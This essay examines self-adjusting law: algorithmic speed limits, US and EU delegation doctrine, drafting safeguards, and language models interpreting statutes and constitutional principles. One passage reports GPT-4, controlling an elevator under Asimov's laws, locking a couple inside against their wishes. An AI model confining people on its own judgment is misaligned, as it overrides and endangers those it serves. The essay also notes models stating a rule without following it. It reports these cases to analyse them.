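A citizen needs to know what the law requires in time to obey it. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a requirement that a legal system has to meet to a reasonable degree. The right-hand column applies these requirements to a speed limit that changes every hour.

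| Fuller's requirement | What an hourly speed limit would need |
|---|---|
| Rules are general | The same limit for everyone on that stretch of road |
| Officials publicise them | Working signs, or a display in every car |
| They apply to future conduct | No fines for driving before the change appeared |
| People can understand them | A plain number |
| They do not contradict each other | One limit where two systems overlap |
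| People are able to obey them | Enough distance to slow from 100 to 70 km/h |
| They stay reasonably constant | Hard to meet by design |
| Officials enforce them as announced | Cameras that use the limit on the sign |

Engineers could meet most of these. Suppose signs are 3 km apart, and the limit drops from 100 to 80 km/h thirty seconds after a driver passes one. At 100 km/h she reaches the next sign after 108 seconds, so for 78 seconds she is speeding with no way of knowing it. A rule that her limit is the one displayed when she passed the last sign would solve the problem.

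Constancy is more difficult. A defender could say that the goal and the formula stay constant and only the number changes, as with an indexed pension. That may be enough for drivers, who rarely plan a journey around a difference of 10 km/h. But the manager of the cement works in the earlier pollution example had full notice of this quarter's emissions cap and could still lose $6 million on a filter, because nobody could tell her what the caps would be over the filter's ten-year life.

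The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt distinguishes code-driven from data-driven regulation. As Ződi and Bódig (2025) summarise her distinction in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, code-driven law expresses norms in computer code, while data-driven law predicts legal judgments. The toll formula is code-driven, and a speed limit from a model refitted to accident records is closer to the data-driven kind. An expert can work through the possible results of code beforehand, but nobody can reinterpret a word of it when an unexpected case arises. A learned model's results depend on past data, and there may be no rule for anyone to read.

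Hildebrandt's *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) proposes "agonistic machine learning" for data-driven systems. Developers, lawyers and the people subject to decisions would have to build adversarial questioning into the design. For the speed limit, this might mean giving a residents' group the accident records and letting it present a rival model.

Some technology avoids the problem of notice by making disobedience impossible. Ződi and Bódig mention golf carts that satellite positioning keeps on a set path. If a car could not exceed the current limit, its driver would not need to look for signs. But Ződi and Bódig argue that a rule guides people as a norm only if they can still break it in practice. In such a car, the driver rushing to a hospital at 95 km/h could no longer break the limit and then ask a court to excuse her.

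Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett are more optimistic in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They expect that easier prediction and communication will let lawmakers state a goal and have machines turn it into "microdirectives", precise instructions for each situation. An experienced driver on a dry road might see a limit of 95 km/h on her dashboard, while a new driver behind her sees a limit of 80. This would combine the flexibility of a standard with the clarity of a rule.

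Tailored instructions would tell people exactly what the law requires of them in one situation, but give them almost no idea what it will require in the next. They would also make it difficult for people to compare their treatment with other people's. When every driver has the same limit, a wrong one affects thousands of people, who can complain together. A driver with a personal limit of 80 who sees a faster car ahead can't tell whether her own limit is a mistake. Ződi and Bódig report the legal theorist William Lucy's view that modern law usually treats people as identical and judges them by the same general standards, an approach that personal limits would abandon.

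Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, whose 2023 book *The Legal Singularity* is Markou's main target, answer both complaints. By Markou's account, they argue that tax and negligence law already treat people individually, and that ordinary citizens and even lawyers struggle to find out what the law requires. They also report predicting the outcomes of cases under one US tax doctrine with more than 90% accuracy. These are fair points against anyone who idealises existing law. But accuracy on past cases mainly concerns single decisions of a familiar kind. It would not help the cement manager, who needs to predict a requirement that does not exist yet.

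Markou objects more to what he calls "continuous steering" than to inaccurate prediction. Courts normally decide individual disputes after something has happened, somebody has complained and both sides have argued. He thinks the delays in this process give people a chance to contest a rule and the legal system a chance to reconsider it. Automated regulation shortens the time between detection and response, and shifts attention from judging past conduct to shaping future conduct.

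He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between two kinds of expectation. People revise a cognitive expectation when events contradict it, as a forecaster does after a wrong forecast. They keep a normative expectation despite violations, so a theft does not weaken the rule against stealing. Suppose drivers on a road with an 80 km/h limit average 90. Police would treat them as lawbreakers, and the limit would stay at 80. A learning system designed to achieve an actual speed of 80 might lower the limit to 70, having learned that people drive 10 km/h too fast. A driver who had always obeyed the limit would then have to slow down because others were speeding.

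Markou concludes that a legal order run entirely this way would no longer be law, even if its outputs were formally valid. That conclusion depends on Luhmann's account of law. It also applies much better to Aidid and Alarie's comprehensive scheme than to a statute that lets software set one number and leaves fines, defences and appeals to the courts. Some of the delay Markou defends protects nobody, since he admits that existing courts are slow, expensive and harder for poor people to use.

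His concern about time still matters in practice for a modest system. If a driver challenges Monday's limit and the court hears her case six months later, a model that staff refit every month will have changed six times. The judge can cancel her fine, but a finding about how the old model worked may no longer apply to the one in use.

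## Limits, delegation and review written into the statute

American courts have dealt with a legal requirement that changed faster than a lawsuit could proceed. Telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets their payments every quarter. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, joined a phone company and several consumers in challenging the rate for the first three months of 2022. By the time the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the FCC had replaced that rate 13 times. The justices heard the case anyway, under an exception for disputes that end too soon to be resolved in court and are likely to recur. A driver could try the same argument against a limit that changes every hour, but she would do better to challenge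 the method of setting limits, because it stays in place when the limit changes.

The FCC's rate is the fund's expected spending in the next quarter divided by the companies' expected revenue. At a rate of 25%, a company that expects to earn $100 million pays $25 million. When the fund collects too much or too little, its administrator corrects for the difference in the next quarter, so the levy is a simple, legally binding feedback loop. A new rate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after announcing it. Although people prepare the projections and no part of the scheme learns, the case bears directly on how much of a self-adjusting requirement a legislature may leave open.

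### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate decisions to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under the majority opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, judges ask whether Congress has made clear what general policy the agency must pursue and where its authority ends. They also ask whether courts and the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. Congress has to give more guidance on a power that affects the whole economy than on a technical matter such as which grain elevators count as "country" elevators.

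The Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down under it, both in 1935. One let the President ban shipments of petroleum but gave no criterion for doing so. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for trade and industry throughout the country. The Court has upheld powers to set "just and reasonable" rates, to regulate in the "public interest" and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

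Consumers' Research argued that a levy needs a firmer limit, such as a fixed rate or a numerical cap. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in the majority opinion that a statute letting the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion would pass that test while leaving the agency free to do almost whatever it liked. The actual statute has no number, but it requires the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for the programmes. The majority read this as both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC must raise enough to fund the programmes and no more. The word "sufficient" can set those limits only because Congress also described what the money is for, which is services that are essential, affordable and already common in people's homes.

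The invented highway act required a minister to reduce accidents "without unduly lengthening journeys". As a US federal statute, it would very probably meet the constitutional test for delegation, because it states a policy and "unduly" is no vaguer than words the Supreme Court has accepted. Yet the speed limit could still be anything from 100 down to 70 km/h, depending on how the ministry weighted accidents against journey time. A statute can therefore meet the test and still leave its most political choice to the people who draft the software specification.

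### Whether a formula is a principle

Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning should pass the intelligible principle test more easily than ordinary delegation does. An intelligible principle amounts to a goal, and a learning system can't run without a goal, stated as an objective function. They reason that if a goal as loose as the public interest is good enough, a precise and measurable one must be too. They also expect that any Congress that deliberately authorised such a system would know it had to supply the goal.

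The argument shows that the function is clear, but not that Congress chose it. The Supreme Court addressed this difference in a 2001 case about air-quality standards. A lower court had thought that the Environmental Protection Agency could save its power by reading the statute more narrowly. The justices held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation this way, because picking the missing standard would itself be an exercise of legislative power. An agency's formula, however exact, therefore has no bearing on whether the delegation is constitutional.

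If Congress enacts the objective function, including its weights, Coglianese and Lehr are right. If Congress enacts the words "public interest" and the agency writes the function, the statute will probably survive too, but only because of those words. If Congress told an agency to maximise any formula the agency chose, the statute would contain no principle, however precise the formula. Kagan's $5 trillion example likewise shows that a precise number need not supply a principle.

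Another objection concerns who receives the power. Courts dislike statutes that let private companies make binding rules, because companies have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr answer that an algorithm has no business interests, that officials specify what it optimises, and that they can switch it off. In their design, a workplace-safety regulator writes several possible regulations, simulates how profit-seeking employers would respond to each, and lets the software pick the one with the best score. They compare such software to a thermometer that food inspectors use when deciding how cold to keep fish.

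The thermometer comparison suits a model that forecasts accidents at 80 km/h better than a system that also applies a weight and chooses the limit. Two good thermometers in the same refrigerator should agree, but two speed-limit systems with the same data and different weights can differ by 30 km/h without either being faulty.

The 2025 ruling gives some support to the argument about control. A private company prepares the projections for the Universal Service Fund, and the Supreme Court found this acceptable because the FCC can revise them and has the final say. But the projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, so the power to intervene was enough for the Court, whether or not officials often use it. A limit that changes every hour leaves no time for a 14-day review, and Coglianese and Lehr concede that in fast-moving settings officials may only be able to correct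 a system afterwards.

Procedural requirements are a bigger obstacle than the Constitution. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Coglianese and Lehr note that if each output is a rule, running the algorithm again on new data would require a new round of comments whenever the answer changed. They expect agencies to claim an exemption for good cause. The rule could instead provide that an algorithm will set the number continuously, which would probably avoid the repeated rounds but make it harder for the agency to give reasons for any particular number. Their 2017 analysis also relied on courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency now takes a greater risk if it relies on an old statute for authority to use an algorithm.

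The risk can be large. President Trump imposed tariffs under a statute that lets the President "regulate … importation" in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that those words did not cover tariffs. By then, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). An agency with power to "regulate traffic" should be equally wary of assuming that its software may charge tolls.

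Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains that the justices split over the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. According to The Regulatory Review, the doctrine is more tenuous after the decision. Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* notes that the Court has generally used the doctrine to restrain agencies instead of reviving the limit on delegation. But in June 2026, Chief Justice Roberts called the FTC's power to define unfair business practices "startlingly abstract", and Justice Gorsuch was even more critical. A drafter who assumes that courts will keep enforcing the limit on delegation as loosely as they have for the past 90 years could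 be wrong.

### The European Union's stricter list

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an EU law may let the European Commission supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and it must settle the essential elements itself. Legislators can reserve the right to revoke the power, or to block a particular measure within a set period, usually two months.

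In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea under older procedures when it annulled rules on patrolling sea borders. The judges held that giving border guards enforcement powers required political choices that weighed conflicting interests, and that the legislature had to make those choices. The weight in the highway formula also balances conflicting interests, so a European challenger could argue that legislators had to enact it, though an American challenger would have much less chance of success.

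The blocking period would rule out a speed limit that changes every hour if each change counted as a separate measure. The Commission would have to adopt the adjustment method once, give legislators time to object, and then use the method to set each limit. Legislators could then veto the method but not a particular limit.

### What an enabling statute could contain

A well-drafted statute would go further than either system requires. The table fills out the highway act with invented provisions.

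| Provision | In the invented highway act |
|---|---|
| Purposes, in order of priority | First, keep accidents under the hard limit. Then minimise (2 × accidents) + minutes per trip |
| Metrics | Accidents in police and hospital records, and average journey time, both published monthly |
| Hard limit | 12 accidents a year |
| Permitted range | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Protected rights | The same limit for every driver on a stretch of road, and no fine unless a working sign displayed it |
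| Responsible official | The director of road safety, who signs each new version of the system |
| Appeal | Drivers can contest fines, and residents can contest the method |
| Fallback rule | 70 km/h whenever the system fails or the director suspends it |

When a statute ranks safety above travel time, no saving in minutes counts until the road meets its limit on accidents. Weighting the two instead would allow a large enough saving to justify any number of extra accidents.

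The right of appeal depends on records. A judge who hears a case after several refits needs the version of the algorithm that was in use at the time, its data and the limit then shown on the sign. The act should require the ministry to keep all three until the appeal period ends. It should also let the court order a change to the current version if it has the same fault.

Naming one official answers the lower court's objection in the telephone case that nobody could tell whether Congress, the FCC or the private company was responsible for the size of the levy. The Supreme Court rejected the constitutional claim, holding that two lawful delegations did not combine to make an unlawful one, but its ruling did not make the arrangement any easier for a customer to follow.

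The official's independence is a separate problem. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the President dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without one of the reasons listed in the statute. According to Reason's *Here Are Some Ways SCOTUS Can Constrain Federal Agencies* (2026), the decision applies broadly to agency leaders who had similar protection. Congress could still make the head of an agency sign each version of a system, but it could no longer count on protecting her from dismissal if she suspended one that the President liked. If published figures triggered the suspension automatically, it would depend less on her willingness to risk dismissal.

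### A ceiling of 12 accidents

With the earlier figures, a ceiling of 12 accidents a year rules out 90 and 100 km/h, whatever the weight. The system would choose 80 km/h for any weight up to about 2.7 and 70 km/h above that. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.4, as the haulage lobby wanted, would therefore leave the choice at 80 km/h.

This protection depends on the model correctly predicting 12 accidents a year at 80 km/h. Suppose a new warehouse brings more trucks onto the road, and accidents at 80 km/h rise to 15 a year. If nobody updates the model, the system still predicts 12, keeps the limit at 80 and reports that it has complied, because the ceiling applies only to the forecast. The statute should therefore apply the ceiling to recorded accidents and require someone other than the staff who run the model to count them.

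Updating the model might not be enough either. If accidents rose by a quarter at every speed, the 10 a year expected at 70 km/h would become 12.5, and no limit in the permitted range would meet the ceiling of 12. More computation could not resolve this conflict between the statute's purposes. A fallback limit of 80 km/h, which met the ceiling on the original figures, would result in 15 accidents a year, so the table uses 70. That would still exceed the ceiling by half an accident a year, so the act should also require the director to report to the legislature, which can pay for a crash barrier or raise the ceiling.

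The number of accidents varies by chance from year to year. If accidents happen independently at a steady average of 12 a year, there will be more than 12 in about 42% of years, and 15 or more in about 23%. A year with 15 accidents is therefore weak evidence that the road has become more dangerous. A total of 45 over three years is better evidence, since chance alone would produce a total that high only about 8% of the time. But by then the road has had nine more accidents than the ceiling allows. The statute has to specify the period over which accidents are counted, because otherwise the ministry will choose it after seeing the results.

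### Watching the system after launch

The extra trucks from the warehouse are an example of drift, a change in the world or in the system that makes the system's earlier tests a poor guide to how it performs now. Staff can look for drift in the inputs, such as the share of trucks in the traffic, or in the gap between the model's forecasts and what happens. A sensor could detect the extra trucks within a week, long before the accident records showed any effect. They would be a good reason to check the forecast, though not proof that it was wrong.

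A suspension trigger gives monitoring results a legal effect. Suppose the act suspends the system after any year with 20 or more accidents. If the true average is still 12, this will cause a false alarm in only about 2% of years. If the average has risen to 15, the trigger will miss the change in about seven years out of eight. Lowering the threshold to 15 accidents would catch the change in about half of such years, but would also suspend the system in nearly one year in four when the average is still 12. Changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so legislators who want to avoid both need more data, for example from several similar roads together.

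Staged trials before launch reduce the number of people a mistake can hurt. The ministry could first run the system without displaying the limits it sets, then use it on one stretch of road, and then extend it. Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check exposed a bias that earlier tests had missed. Among the documented cases, it is the best evidence that a safeguard changed what happened to a public system.

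Different changes need different levels of approval. A new speed limit within the range could take effect automatically. A monthly refit might need the director's signature and a test against recent accidents. A new input, such as the age of drivers, could need a public consultation, and a new weight should need a vote. If the act does not specify these approvals, the staff who make a change will also decide whether it is important enough to report.

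### Plans for change in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to set similar limits for medical software. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If a model were retrained every month, its manufacturer might spend most of the time waiting for approval. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies.

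FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for changing software with AI describe the changes, include a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application. For example, a plan for software that detects a heart defect in ultrasound images might allow the company to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the defects in a reserved set of images. The plan would not let the company use the software for a different disease.

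A speed-limit system could have a similar plan that might permit monthly refits, specify the test each new version had to pass, and require staff to restore the previous version after a failure. This is only an analogy, because the FDA's plans govern products, not self-adjusting law. A device company has to satisfy an outside regulator, whereas a transport ministry might write the plan, run the tests and approve the result itself. Hospitals can also stop buying a device, but drivers have to obey the speed limit.

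### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and certain uses of them. Its definition covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning they can keep learning in use. Because of the word "may", a model that does not learn after deployment can also fall under the Act. The recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A published toll formula would therefore usually be outside the Act, even if it produced a $40 toll that no legislator had expected.

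The strictest duties fall on high-risk systems, which include some that manage road traffic, assess claims for public benefits or assist the police. Article 15 covers feedback loops like those that can arise in predictive policing. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

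Article 43 resembles the FDA's plans. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and needs another after any substantial modification. Changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. For many uses the developer does the assessment itself, which is a weaker check than approval by an outside body. The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release and to correct or withdraw those that break the rules.

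None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so nobody can say how well Article 15 controls feedback in practice. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as policing and benefits, and a year later for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

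The Act is also only a model for self-adjusting law. If a government used a learning system to set speed limits, the Act might govern the software's testing, records and human oversight. It would not settle whether the legislature had lawfully delegated that power to the system, or how heavily the system should weigh accidents.

### Tripwires, translation and the threat of repeal

Cuéllar and Huq suggest "tripwires" for law that itself contains an algorithm. These would prevent excessive use of the state's coercive power, capture by private interests and breaches of rights such as due process. Their essay does not specify what would set off a tripwire, and the 20-accident trigger shows how much depends on that detail. Accidents are easy to count, but a tripwire for capture by an industry would need some measure of capture, which the industry would have every reason to keep low.

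They also propose that digital regulations include a mechanism for translating the current standard into ordinary language. Drivers and judges would benefit, but a translation can be wrong, as the language model's description of its budgeting formula was. The statute should specify whether the code or the translation prevails. One sensible rule would let anyone who followed the published translation use it as a defence, so that the agency that issued a bad translation would bear the consequences.

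Their toughest proposal is a periodic audit for bias in practice, with repeal of the statute as a possible penalty for failure. An agency that cares about its programme would take such an audit seriously. But auditors may hesitate to fail a useful law if that could lead to its repeal, and opponents of the law may press for a failure whatever the evidence shows. Amsterdam's experience suggests another difficulty, because a second bias appeared there after the first was corrected. Auditors would find it easier to impose a milder penalty, such as suspending the affected part and returning to the fallback rule.

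Cuéllar and Huq imagine a federal agency that would obtain, test and audit these tools and receive complaints from the public. The people who check a system would then be separate from the people who run it, unlike in a ministry that applied an FDA-style plan to itself. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, both groups would answer to the same President. Cuéllar and Huq also insist that some people must accept responsibility for the use of coercive power and face consequences such as lost income or damaged reputations. A signature on each version of the software would at least identify them.

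These are all proposals, and Cuéllar and Huq report no trials of them. Most of the safeguards that have been used in practice come from simpler systems. Switzerland's maximum of 120 francs stopped its CO2 levy from rising further, and the narrow steps in San Francisco's parking formula kept price changes small. The telephone levy has survived a constitutional challenge, but that tested whether it was lawful, not whether it sets good rates. The FDA has authorised devices with change plans, but doctors supervise these products. No documented case combines a learning system, binding legal limits and the full set of provisions in the table.

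### Expiry dates and past majorities

Cuéllar and Huq fear that a system could pass every audit and still carry out the wishes of people who have lost power. Later legislatures now influence how agencies carry out old statutes by setting budgets and pressuring agency heads. Software that follows an enacted formula leaves less room for either.

This could happen in the highway example. Suppose one majority enacts a weight of 2 minutes per accident, which gives a limit of 80 km/h. Ten years later, safer cars have halved the accidents at every speed, and a new majority values each accident at 4 minutes. With half the accidents and twice the weight, the new majority also wants 80, but the system still uses 2 and raises the limit to 90. Under a fixed limit of 80, the new majority would not have needed to act. Now it has to pass an amendment, which in the United States means getting a bill through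 both chambers and past the President.

Fixed rules also entrench old choices. If the new majority had kept the weight of 2, an old fixed limit of 80 would have frustrated its aims, while the adaptive system would have set the limit at 90. But an outdated fixed rule tends to cause visible problems that bring the subject back to the legislature. An adaptive rule can prevent those problems and so remove the occasion for a debate. Cuéllar and Huq see some merit in this because it concentrates power at the moment of enactment, when voters are most likely to be paying attention and can judge their representatives by the result. That argument is stronger for a high-profile statute than for a weight in the annex to a highway bill.

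An expiry date forces the debate to happen, but its record in ordinary law is mixed. Renewal can become routine for years before a power suddenly lapses. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set several new surveillance powers to expire in 2005. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the rest. In March 2020 the two chambers failed to agree, and the power to demand business records went back to a narrower version from before 2001.

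Legislators could make only the weight and the ceiling in the highway act lapse every five years, while the sensors, the testing and the rights of appeal continue. They would then have to vote again on how much an accident should count, with five years of results to consider. The fallback rule would affect that vote. If the limit drops to 70 km/h when the weight lapses, members who want 70 can get it by blocking renewal, and everyone else will have to bargain with them.

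## Language models that apply or revise statutory text

A legislature that can't agree on a weight, even for five years, could keep the phrase "without unduly lengthening journeys" and have a large language model apply it. The model would receive the statute, a statement of its purposes, a selection of past rulings and a description of the new case, and would write a decision with reasons. Nobody would have to turn safety and travel time into a score. An amendment would take effect as soon as somebody gave the model the new text, with no need to relabel past cases or refit parameters.

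Getting from the text to a decision takes several steps:

1. Officials assemble the file of statutes, purposes and past rulings.
2. Someone describes the new case in words.
3. The model works out whether the rule covers the case at all.
4. It gives the disputed words a meaning, from their ordinary sense, their purpose or both.
5. It compares the case with the past rulings.
6. It writes the decision, and an official or another program carries it out.

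Every step before the last involves interpretation, including the two that look clerical. A ministry that puts the minister's speech in the file adopts Tan's view of where to find a legislature's intention, while one that leaves it out adopts Doerfler's. A clerk who writes "motorised vehicle" instead of "child's scooter with a small battery" may have decided the case before the model starts.

### No vehicles in the park

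In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked whether a rule against vehicles in a public park would cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, and lawyers have debated the question ever since. Lon Fuller replied by asking whether the rule would cover a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial.

Suppose a town adopted the rule "No vehicles in the park" that year, and the council recorded two purposes in its minutes, quiet and children's safety. The table shows some plausible readings.

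| In the park | Dictionary meaning of "vehicle" | Quiet as the only purpose | Safety as the only purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric scooter at 25 km/h | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Mobility scooter at walking pace | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ambulance with its siren on | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Army truck on a pedestal | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Portable loudspeaker | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

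The dictionary reading is easy to predict, but it keeps out a disabled visitor and an ambulance. An equally literal reader could let the electric scooter in if the local traffic code defines a vehicle as something that needs a number plate.

A purposive reading gives a sensible result for the mobility scooter. For the electric scooter, the two purposes conflict, so the model has to rank them. The highway act also left out the weight to give each purpose, but here software supplies it separately in each case and nobody writes it down. Banning the loudspeaker would serve the purpose of quiet, but the council banned vehicles, not noise, and on Ekins's view of legislation a reader should not choose a new means of achieving that purpose.

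### Nay's case for legal standards

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) makes the fullest argument for using law in this way, although it is about steering AI systems in general, not statutes that adjust themselves. Nay starts from the fact that nobody can list the right action for every situation a capable system might meet. Engineers train the system on some situations, with a score that captures only part of what people value, and it then has to act in others.

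Legislators and the parties to a contract can't foresee every case either. They deal with this partly by using legal standards, which let people apply a shared understanding to situations that nobody described in advance. One of Nay's examples is fiduciary duty, the obligation to put another person's interests ahead of one's own. A trustee appointed in 1990 would still be bound by that duty when deciding whether to invest in cryptocurrency, even though her instructions didn't mention it.

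Nay also thinks law is the most legitimate source of the values themselves. Democratic lawmaking has an authoritative way to combine conflicting views, and a court can settle what a disputed provision means. Surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the beliefs of AI developers offer no such way to combine views. He concedes that law partly reflects who held power in the past and is an imperfect summary of what citizens want.

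The argument is persuasive about why a standard can outlast a list of instructions, but it is a weaker case for letting a model apply the standard unsupervised. Fiduciary duty works partly because a beneficiary can sue and a judge can correct the trustee, and training a model on every trust case does not provide that oversight. A model that can state what a standard requires may also fail to follow it. For example, it could explain the purpose of the park rule perfectly and still give harsh answers if its training had rewarded it for upholding fines.

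Another risk is that if models write many of the rulings, later models will use those rulings as past interpretations, much as the patrol's own records determined where it went next. The authority that Nay finds in court decisions would then come partly from earlier models.

### How often models disagree about the same rule

AI companies already use written principles to shape their models' behaviour. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and its judgements about which answers comply become training data. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats such principles as a kind of statute and measures how far different readers agree about them.

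In the opening example, GPT-4 controlled an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. An earlier passenger had told the model about a deadly virus and a strict lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When prompted that some time had passed, it applied the same laws but released the couple, on the ground that further confinement might do more harm than good.

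To measure disagreement, He and colleagues asked several readers whether a chatbot's reply complied with a rule, and calculated the entropy of their answers:

D = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of readers who gave each answer, and Σ means the sum over all the answers. With two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the readers split evenly. Among five readers, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

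Five openly available language models judged replies from real chatbot conversations against 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its model Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. On two of those 20, the figure was above 85%. One required the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. These figures include conversations where only one model dissented, so they don't mean that the models usually split evenly.

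He and colleagues then told each model to read the rules narrowly or broadly, and looked at the conversations where the choice of instruction reversed the answer. Without either instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, but to different degrees and not on every rule. Most, for example, read a duty to "be ethical and moral" narrowly. A council that bought a model to apply its park rule would therefore also get that model's tendency to read rules narrowly or broadly, probably without knowing which.

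The panel included two generations each of the Qwen and Gemma models, but its disagreement figures pool all five models, so they don't isolate the effect of an upgrade. Other work finds that answers can vary even within a single version. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly put the same 500 questions, drawn from real cases, to three leading models, with the settings as close to deterministic as possible. All three sometimes changed their answer about which side should win. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider found that changing the format of a question about the meaning of a legal term could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

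These experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Newer ones may well be steadier, but there is little evidence on that. In Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem*, law professor Daniel Ho complains that people know surprisingly little about how legal AI systems perform or how likely they are to make mistakes. He cites more than 1,700 legal cases involving invented facts, precedents or laws. That count doesn't give an error rate without the number of cases in which people used AI, but it shows that the file of past rulings needs checking before a model relies on it.

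### Making the readings agree

One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and instruct every reader how to interpret it. He and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions. Two called for the narrow and broad readings, and ten were adapted from the canons judges use to interpret statutes. Using 5,000 conversations, they tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when readers received no instruction.

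The researchers picked rules that had produced high disagreement without instructions, which may explain part of that result. Many of the 12 instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. A legislature could copy this remedy by enacting an interpretation clause, as many already do for human judges. For the park, the clause might state that safety outranks quiet, which would settle the electric scooter case by supplying the ranking that the original rule left out.

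The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A small language model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged replies under each of the 12 instructions in turn, as if it were 12 different readers. In one version, the software kept whichever wording produced the least disagreement and repeated the process. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded the small model for agreement and penalised it for straying from the original text. The table shows shortened versions of five rules with their best revisions, and the average disagreement over the same 5,000 conversations.

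| Original duty | Revised duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
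| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The starting figures were moderate. Even the most disputed of these rules had roughly the level of disagreement, about 0.41, that results when one of 12 readers dissents in every conversation.

Seven people checked the revisions for changes in meaning, and in each of these five cases most found no substantial shift. The first three revisions nevertheless turn a duty to act into a duty to refrain. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, a strict reader of the original rule could object that the recipe does nothing to oppose torture, while a more relaxed reader would think the rule doesn't apply. Under the revised rule, both agree that the recipe passes. But a reply that neutrally described a torture chamber might fail the original rule and pass the revised one.

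Agreement is therefore a proxy, and a rewriting program can raise it by narrowing the rule. "No cars in the park" would get nearly unanimous answers about the electric scooter, because the rule would no longer apply to scooters. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a rewritten rule matches its author's intent. They also tested only short principles for chatbots, whereas a statute has definitions, exceptions and cross-references that could settle a doubt or create a new one.

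### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to use AI to propose changes to its laws. On 14 April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to bring AI into every stage of lawmaking. Al Khawaldeh (2025), in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws*, reports that the promised system would track the daily effect of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest updates. It would draw on a single map of national legislation, linked to court decisions, executive procedures and public services, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*.

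Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* reports that officials project the system could speed up the legislative cycle by up to 70%. A ten-month process could then take as little as three months if the 70% is a cut in time, or about six if it is an increase in speed. Either way, a government could amend a law before the effects of the last amendment were clear. Daily data would not solve this, because unemployment may fall the month after a new labour law for unrelated reasons.

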